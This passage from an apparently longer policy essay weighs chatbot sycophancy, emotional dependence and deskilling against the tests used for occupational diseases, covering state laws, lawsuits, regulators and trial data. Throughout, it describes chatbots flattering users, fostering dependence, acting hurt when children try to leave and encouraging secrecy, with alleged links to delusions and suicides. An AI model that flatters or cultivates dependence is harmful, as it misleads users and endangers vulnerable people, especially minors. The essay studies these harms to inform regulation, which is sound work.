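| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | Bans outputs designed to promote emotional dependence in minors |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | Bars chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Bars chatbots from posing as a human or a friend to minors |

California passed SB 243 after several teenagers had died. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, spoke in favour of the bill. Her account probably did more for it than any study, much as the film about Alice Jefferson did for the asbestos rules. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and operators to have a procedure for users in crisis and give minors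 extra protection from sexual content. An early draft would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers playing, but legislators removed the ban. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports won't give California any figures on dependence.

At least eleven states now require companion chatbots to remind people that they are talking to AI. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists the intervals as three hours in most states and one hour for minors in Connecticut and Washington. The man with five virtual lovers, whose case Vasiliu retells from another publication, spent about two hours a day with them, so he would not normally have seen a three-hour reminder. A teenager who uses a companion for half an hour each night would not see an hourly one. Even when a reminder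 appears, it might change little, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were just as swayed by flattery when they believed an AI had written it.

Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls Washington's and Oregon's chatbot acts a "next generation" because they cover design and the pursuit of engagement. Washington forbids several techniques with minors, including simulating a romantic bond, acting hurt when a child tries to leave, encouraging secrecy from adults, and producing outputs "designed to promote social isolation or emotional dependence" (Mondaq, *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*).

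The word "designed" may cause trouble, because a company that trained its chatbot on users' approval could argue that it designed the chatbot to please people and that dependence was an accident. Oregon's wording has a different gap. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, operators there must stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Read literally, this forbids a chatbot from pretending to need a child, but a child can come to need a chatbot that never pretends this.

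New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the latest of these acts on 28 October 2026. It defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" and bans them for users under 18. They include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*), and pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The state attorney general can sue violators, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot. If New York uses this power, its enforcement will go well beyond Britain's under its asbestos regulations, which led to two prosecutions in 37 years.

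California went further in September 2026. Levy reports that developers there will have to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new laws also limit chatbot sessions. This is an exposure limit, like the American cap on cotton dust. But when regulators set that cap, they had studies showing how many workers would fall ill at each level of dust. Nobody has comparable data for minutes spent with a chatbot, and Milton and colleagues found no clear link between session length and feeling dependent.

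The EU's AI Act protects adults as well as minors, unlike these American rules on design and sessions. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether or not the distortion is intended. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. However, the ban applies only if the manipulation leads a person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and someone who drifts away from their friends over a year may never make such a decision. The Act's code of practice for the most powerful models, which companies sign voluntarily, singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It defines manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions, so it does not cover the manipulation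 of a lonely user.

China has the most direct rules on dependence. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required them to assess users' dependence, step in when they found addiction, and show a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect in July 2026 and reportedly also forbid excessive pandering to users, which would make them one of the few laws anywhere to address sycophancy. The duty to assess dependence is the rules' weak point because researchers do not agree on how to measure it, so a provider could comply by using whichever test showed the least dependence.

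### Regulators and attorneys general

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor their effects on children and teenagers. The commission used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. In 2026 it began an investigation. That October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

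The commission can demand internal records that outside researchers don't have, and it sometimes publishes what it learns from industry studies. But an inquiry alone does not mean that the commission has recognized a harm.

The clearest official statement on sycophancy came from state attorneys general. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, let independent auditors examine their models, and set up procedures for recalling them. Their evidence was mainly reported deaths and other cases from the news. The letter is not legally binding, but it matters because the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

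In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. Levy reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults in violation of consumer protection law. In such cases a state generally has to prove an unfair or deceptive practice. It does not have to prove that the product made a particular person ill, so it can avoid the question of specific causation, on which many asbestos and cotton workers lost their claims.

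### Lawsuits and trials

Families who sue over a death face the question of whether a chatbot contributed to it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 over her son's death, arguing that the chatbot was a defective product and that its makers had been negligent. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle this and several other cases in January 2026, before any jury had to decide whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

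Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. Four of those concerned suicides, and in the other three, surviving plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT for delusions or breakdowns. They describe the model as dangerously sycophantic, so a verdict for them would be the closest a court has come to recognizing that harm. By late 2026, apparently no suit against a chatbot maker had reached a verdict.

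Most of these cases end in a death, which gives a slow-building harm a date and an event it otherwise lacks. Lawyers have practical reasons to choose such cases, because a jury can see the loss and the damages may cover the cost of experts. Someone who has merely grown lonelier, or can no longer write a letter unaided, would struggle to interest a lawyer.

Social media companies have gone to trial over a harm that no single event caused. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta had argued that her troubles came from her home life. Under California law, the jurors could accept that her home life contributed and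 still find the companies liable, as long as the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, meaning more than a trivial one.

This test is closer to Australia's "material degree" than to Britain's doubled risk, and a plaintiff can meet it even if most of her distress had other causes. The Los Angeles plaintiff also did not need a diagnosis of social media addiction, which neither manual contains. The verdict binds only the parties, and both companies said they would appeal. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Neither case involved chatbots, but families suing chatbot makers rely on much the same argument as the Los Angeles plaintiff, who attacked the product's design rather than anything users had posted on it.

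### What companies test before release

After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in 2025, it promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and users liked the new version. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Anthropic also tests its models for sycophancy and publishes results when it releases the models.

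On paper, a bad result can stop a release at OpenAI. The company has not published what score would stop a release, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model has ever failed. The April 2025 version of its framework for dangerous capabilities sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not for dependence or sycophancy. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, but by that it meant large changes in people's beliefs in high-stakes settings.

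All these tests examine what the model writes. A company cannot test for the harm itself, because it may have only a few weeks before a release and dependence can take months to appear. The tests are like measuring dust in a card room without examining the workers. Researchers established how illness varied with exposure to cotton dust, but they have not yet established how harm varies with flattery, so it is unclear whether a model that scores 20 percent better on a sycophancy test leaves its users any better off.

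In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The decision followed lawsuits and questions from regulators, and the company did not concede that its product had harmed anyone. No large developer appears to test, before releasing a model, whether it erodes users' skills, although Anthropic published an experiment in which programmers who used AI learned less than those who did not.

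### The three harms compared

The table covers the six kinds of recognition and adds a row for warnings from officials and expert bodies, which have no binding force.

| Kind of recognition | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the research literature | Yes | Yes, under several competing names | Yes |
| Warning from officials or experts | Letter from 42 attorneys general | WHO-published workshop; research coalition; *International AI Safety Report* | *International AI Safety Report* |
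| Diagnosis in a manual | None | None | None |
| Compensation list | None | None | None |
| Legal limit on exposure or design | Possibly China's ban on excessive pandering | China; Washington and, in part, Oregon, for minors from 2027 | None |
| Court finding against a chatbot maker | None known; suits pending | None known; several suits settled | None |
| Company admission | OpenAI, about its April 2025 update | Partial: OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent of weekly users | None |

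## Would the present evidence on AI pass the tests set for occupational diseases?

On present evidence, Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council would have to turn down all three suspected AI harms, even if it had the power to list them. No study has shown that using a chatbot more than doubles the risk of any defined condition. The harms do better on some of the other tests that doctors and officials have applied to occupational diseases:

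| Test | Sycophancy | Emotional dependence | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined condition | Fails, except for delusions | Partly passes | Passes for single tasks only |
| A measurable exposure | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Consistent studies | Partly passes | Fails | Passes for short-term effects |
| Dose-response | Missing | Irregular | Mostly missing |
| Relative risk above 2 | Missing | Fails so far | Missing |

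### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an exposure, like cotton dust, but nobody has agreed what disease it might cause. Researchers have linked it to stubbornness in quarrels, dissatisfaction with friends and, at worst, delusions. Doctors already diagnose delusions, but the evidence linking them to sycophancy is the thinnest. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 articles by topic and found seven on AI psychosis, six of them purely theoretical. They found no research on how sycophancy affects users' symptoms. Their count leaves out the studies of chat logs and hospital records, but those had no comparison group and would not change the result.

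The exposure is easier to measure, because researchers can score a chatbot's replies for flattery, but they do not all score the same thing. According to the Council's guide, in some fields no two studies define the exposure the same way, which can make it impossible to write the rule for listing a disease.

The best test of consistency is a three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times. Only one of the four main outcomes clearly changed. People with the flattering chatbot became more inclined to take their problems to it, and by the end they were nearly as willing to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.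 They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, this trial included a neutral group. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a flattering chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Some of the effect in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. The two teams measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. The evidence on confidence is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found that people who worked on a puzzle with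 an ordinary GPT model grew slightly more confident in their answers. In the three-week trial, however, flattery made people no more certain of their views than neutral replies did.

Nobody has measured a relative risk for sycophancy, but it can be roughly estimated from the difference in social satisfaction. The flattered group averaged 0.20 standard deviations lower than the neutral group. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and the least satisfied tenth of the neutral group counts as harmed, about 14 percent of the flattered group would fall below the same cutoff, a relative risk of 1.4. Doubling the risk would require a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

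No one has yet given people graded doses of flattery and measured the harm at each dose. Kirk and colleagues came close when they varied how warm a chatbot was. But the warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so their results don't separate the effects of flattery from those of warmth. Sycophancy scores rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting tested to 89 percent at the warmest.

### Emotional dependence

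Emotional dependence at least resembles a disorder, but its definition is still loose. Diel and colleagues found 36 articles on it, 19 of which only correlated answers people gave at a single time. No one had checked the questionnaires against clinicians' assessments. On one questionnaire, 76 percent of 1,000 users scored in the range of light to moderate dependence, so it probably measures ordinary use.

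Studies that followed people over time disagree about whether AI use leads to problems such as anxiety and loneliness, or those problems lead to AI use. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. They also describe a pooled analysis of 21 papers in which loneliness and chatbot use were each associated with more of the other. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by a chatbot were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

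The dose-response evidence is irregular too. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of those who used AI daily, 32.0 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9 percent of the rest, a relative risk of about 1.2. But symptoms were no worse among people who used AI several times a day than among those who used it once a day. On a 27-point scale, once-a-day users scored 1.08 points above people who never used AI, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points above. Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The survey cannot show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

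In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment rose with the chatbot's warmth up to a point, then fell as warmth increased further. This complicates regulation, because a ban on only the warmest chatbots would leave companies free to choose the moderate warmth at which people become most attached.

One published figure seems to pass the doubling test but falls short when converted from an odds ratio to a relative risk. Buck and Maheux found that young adults at elevated risk of psychosis had 2.56 times the odds of using AI several times a day. An odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when the outcome is common, and in this study 53 of the 113 people who used AI that often were at elevated risk (47 percent), compared with 188 of the other 732 (26 percent). The relative risk is therefore about 1.8. The data also come from a screening questionnaire given once, so even a higher figure would be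 weak evidence. The randomized evidence from Kirk and colleagues implies relative risks of about 1.2 and 1.5, but the outcome measured is a pattern of ratings that may not harm anyone.

### Deskilling

Diel and colleagues judged that, of the harms they compared, the loss of mental performance through reliance on AI had the strongest support. Three of the 15 articles they found on this harm were experiments, in which people performed worse after handing a task to a chatbot. Results on critical thinking conflicted, and one study found that people got worse at the task but better at checking the AI's work. No one had studied long-term effects, so the evidence supports a short-term drop in performance much better than a lasting loss of skill.

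Exposure is easy to establish at work, because an employer knows when a system arrived and who used it. The evidence on dose, meaning whether heavier use does more harm, is much weaker. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging tech, emerging mental health risks* cites a study of 666 people in Britain in which those who relied more on AI showed less critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

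Relative risk is a poor measure of deskilling. It compares the share of people in each group who cross a threshold, such as becoming sick, whereas a skill may decline slightly in everyone. Researchers would have to set a pass mark for the skill, and their choice could decide the result. The relative risk will be close to 1 if the test is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI, but a few extra failures could double it if the test is so easy that hardly anyone fails. Deskilling is also the harm most closely tied to a job, which the British scheme requires, but the scheme pays for diseases, and the loss of a skill is not a disease.

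### An invented example

Like heart disease in shift workers, a harm from chatbots could fail the doubling test for listing and still affect many people. In an invented example, 30 in every 100,000 people develop a serious mental illness each year, and among heavy chatbot users 36 do. The relative risk is 36 ÷ 30, or 1.2, so the illness clearly fails the test. The attributable share is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one case in six. If there are 100 million heavy users, 36,000 of them fall ill each year, and 6,000 of those would have stayed well without the chatbot.

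Researchers would also struggle to detect those 6,000 cases. Suppose they follow one group of heavy users and an equal group of other people for a year. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

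| Relative risk | People needed in each group | Cases expected among others | Cases expected among heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 1.4 million | 430 | 520 |
| 2 | About 78,000 | 24 | 47 |

A study of 78,000 people per group could therefore find a doubled risk but would very likely miss this one.

A cheaper study would start with people who are already ill and compare their past chatbot use with that of healthy people. If a fifth of healthy people were heavy users, about 2,800 people in each group would be enough. But patients who blame a chatbot may remember using it more than they did, so the researchers would need the companies' logs.

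A large study does not solve the problem by itself, because other differences between heavy chatbot users and everyone else can easily produce a relative risk of 1.2. If sleeping badly doubled the risk of this illness, and 40 percent of heavy users slept badly compared with 17 percent of other people, heavy users would fall ill about 1.2 times as often even if chatbots had no effect. Bad sleep could produce a relative risk of 2 only if every heavy user slept badly and nobody else did. Large relative risks therefore deserve more trust than small ones, though a small one may still reflect a real effect.

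### When everyone is exposed

These calculations assume that researchers can find people who are not heavy users. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick people with healthy ones would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the two groups. His real example was soft drinking water, which may raise death rates from heart disease. Researchers could see no connection within Scotland, where all the water is soft. It appeared only when they included parts of Britain with hard water.

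If 98 percent of healthy people in the invented example were heavy users, the study would need about 26,000 patients instead of 2,800. At 100 percent, no number of patients would be enough. Well before that point, the few remaining non-users would be unusual, perhaps very poor, very ill or strongly opposed to technology, and a comparison with them would be misleading.

Few young Americans are still unexposed to generative AI. Buck and Maheux found that only 11 percent of people aged 18 to 25 had never used it, compared with 54 percent of adults of all ages in a survey by Perlis and colleagues. Both surveys date from 2025, so the unexposed groups have probably shrunk since. If researchers do not measure loneliness, skill and mental health while many people are still unexposed, they will not be able to collect those measurements later.

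Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare years or countries, but these will differ in other ways too, and a change in how doctors record an illness can create or hide a trend. Researchers can also ask people to give up AI for a while, or compare kinds of chatbot. The three-week trial of flattery compared flattering replies with neutral ones, so it would work just as well if everyone used a chatbot.

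Rose also pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Women under 30 are each very unlikely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but in his figures they had half of all such babies because they had so many of the births. He therefore distinguished protecting the most vulnerable people from lowering everyone's exposure. Protecting the vulnerable makes sense for delusions, since most known cases involve people who were already ill. Lowering everyone's exposure looks better for sycophancy's effect on friendships. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the main effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities, so there is no obvious group to single out.

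### Where the comparison with dust fails

A company can alter a chatbot overnight, whereas asbestos fibres stayed the same from year to year. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that otherwise favours the comparison with toxic substances, concedes that small changes to a model can greatly affect its safety. The three-week trial ran in early 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Following the people in the invented example for ten years instead of one would cut the number needed to about 143,000 per group, but by then they would have used many different chatbots. This is a severe form of the latency lacuna. Researchers can reduce the problem by defining exposure by a behaviour, such as the share of replies that flatter, instead of by product. They can score any model's replies for that behaviour, much as inspectors could measure dust in any mill,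 whichever machines it had.

No physical examination can detect a person's exposure to a chatbot's flattery, whereas a pathologist could find asbestos in a dead worker's lungs. The cotton workers' case showed that this alone need not prevent recognition. A harder difficulty is that people mostly choose how much to use a chatbot. Heavy users differ from others in ways that distort comparisons, and governments are rightly slower to restrict what adults choose than what employers impose on them. Limits on what a chatbot may write also raise questions of free expression, which limits on dust did not.

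With AI, the benefits and the harm can also go to the same person. The spinner at Rochdale got a wage, but other people got the fireproof cloth. Talking to a chatbot every night may comfort a lonely man and also cause him to lose touch with his brother. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* notes that a small proportion of companion users have reported that the AI prevented a suicide attempt. A regulator has to consider such reports, even though they do not prove that the product is safe.

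In other ways AI is much easier to study. Researchers could not ethically have assigned workers at random to breathe asbestos, but several teams have now randomly assigned people to use chatbots. Diel and colleagues write that randomized trials of harm are often ethically impossible and that they found none, although their review includes the trial by MIT and OpenAI. Their ethical objection holds for trials of psychosis and suicide, but not for a trial that exposes people to mild flattery for a few weeks and lets them stop at any time.

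Exposure records are also far better, at least for researchers who can get the companies' logs, and some effects appear quickly. In the three-week trial, people were more inclined to ask the flattering chatbot for advice from early on, and this lasted throughout. Researchers can therefore learn within a month whether a design changes people at all, which took decades with asbestos. But they cannot assume that an early effect will grow, since the warm chatbot's extra appeal in Kirk and colleagues' trial faded by more than half in four weeks.

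### Recognizing too late and too early

Recognizing asbestos disease late led to tens of thousands of deaths in the Netherlands alone. The United States took the opposite approach with food additives. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbade approval of any additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Critics objected when regulators used it against artificial sweeteners, because the rats in the studies had eaten far more than any person would. Defenders replied that better methods were revealing harms that had always been there.

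The best-known case is saccharin, which the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban in 1977 after rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. Congress suspended the ban the same year and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The clause was too strict because it banned any substance proven able to cause cancer, however small the risk to people. A similar rule for AI would ban any chatbot that made people measurably worse off in one trial, and the small drop in social satisfaction would be enough.

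The saccharin mistake did fairly little damage because Congress could reverse it, whereas the scars in a worker's lungs are permanent. That difference favours acting early, but less strongly for AI than for asbestos, because some of the suspected harms of AI may be reversible. Loneliness may ease within weeks of giving up a chatbot, though a teenager who loses two years of friendships does not get them back. Premature recognition can also do harm, as some doctors believed had happened with repetitive strain injury in Australia. Strict rules would take chatbots away from people who have no one else to talk to, and in the invented example, more than 99.9 percent of heavy users do not develop the illness in a given year.

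The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that societies should not wait for scientists to establish how digital technology affects young minds. It acknowledges a 2024 analysis of 226 studies that found only small effects from social media. Its argument is persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, but the finding of small effects is a much stronger objection to a ban.

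### Different evidence for different acts

How much evidence to require should depend on what the evidence is for. The Council accepts that a list for preventing disease may differ from a list for compensating it. A simple calculation supports this. Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting either way. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, so *p* must exceed *C* ÷ *B*. If a measure costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent, it breaks even when there is a 10 percent chance that the harm is real.

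People will disagree about *B* and *C*, since both depend on what people value. In 1983 an American scientific committee, in a report known as the Red Book, advised regulators to separate the question of how large and how certain a risk is from the question of what to do about it. Officials who do this can admit that the evidence on chatbots is weak and still act on it.

These thresholds would be reasonable for four kinds of action:

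| Act | Cost if the harm is not real | Evidence to require | Harms that qualify now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Money and some privacy | Wide use and a plausible way of doing harm | All three |
| Warning | Small, unless it gives false reassurance | Some evidence of harm, and a trial showing that the warning works | None yet |
| Design rule | Users lose something they like | Randomized evidence of a worse outcome, and an alternative that keeps most of the benefit | Sycophancy, narrowly |
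| Compensation | Payments to people the product did not harm | A defined condition and about a doubled risk | None |

Monitoring needs less evidence to justify it than other measures do, because it produces the evidence they depend on. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users and measure their chatbot use and suicidal thoughts often enough to see which changes first. Clinics that treat early psychosis would be another good place to start, though the numbers that suggest this are small. Psychiatric News reports that in the Vanderbilt hospital study, 61 percent of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29 percent of the 28 who had delusions about AI but had apparently not used it.

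There is direct evidence that warning labels, which look like the next easiest step, do little against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but did not clearly change how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

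The stronger banners may still have had a useful effect. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worth having, and their data cannot rule out that these banners made people feel less in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The stronger banners also made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, so they might reduce exposure over months. Even so, labels failed their best test so far, which is a reason for governments not to rely on them.

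The case for a design rule against flattery is better. Trials have shown that flattery changes what people do or intend, and competition between companies is unlikely to remove it because many users prefer it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 55 percent chose the flattering one. Under such a rule, users would mainly lose the feeling of being understood. They might still get good advice, because people who had a single conversation rated the neutral chatbot about as highly as the flattering one for practical information, although over three weeks people found the flattering one more helpful. The measured harm is small, so the evidence justifies a limit on flattery in personal advice but not a ban on chatbots that give such advice.

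A similar rule against warmth would have less support, since Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to mental health. Evidence that warmth makes vulnerable people worse off would strengthen the case. To limit deskilling, an employer could, at little cost, require staff to do some work without AI wherever mistakes would be dangerous. A general rule requiring this would need evidence that the lost skill does not return with practice.

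Compensation needs the most evidence because it depends on what happened to a particular person. In the invented example, if a government dropped the doubling rule, a scheme could pay every heavy user with the illness a sixth of the full amount. But the scheme would still need an agreed diagnosis and good evidence that the relative risk was 1.2, and no chatbot harm yet has both.
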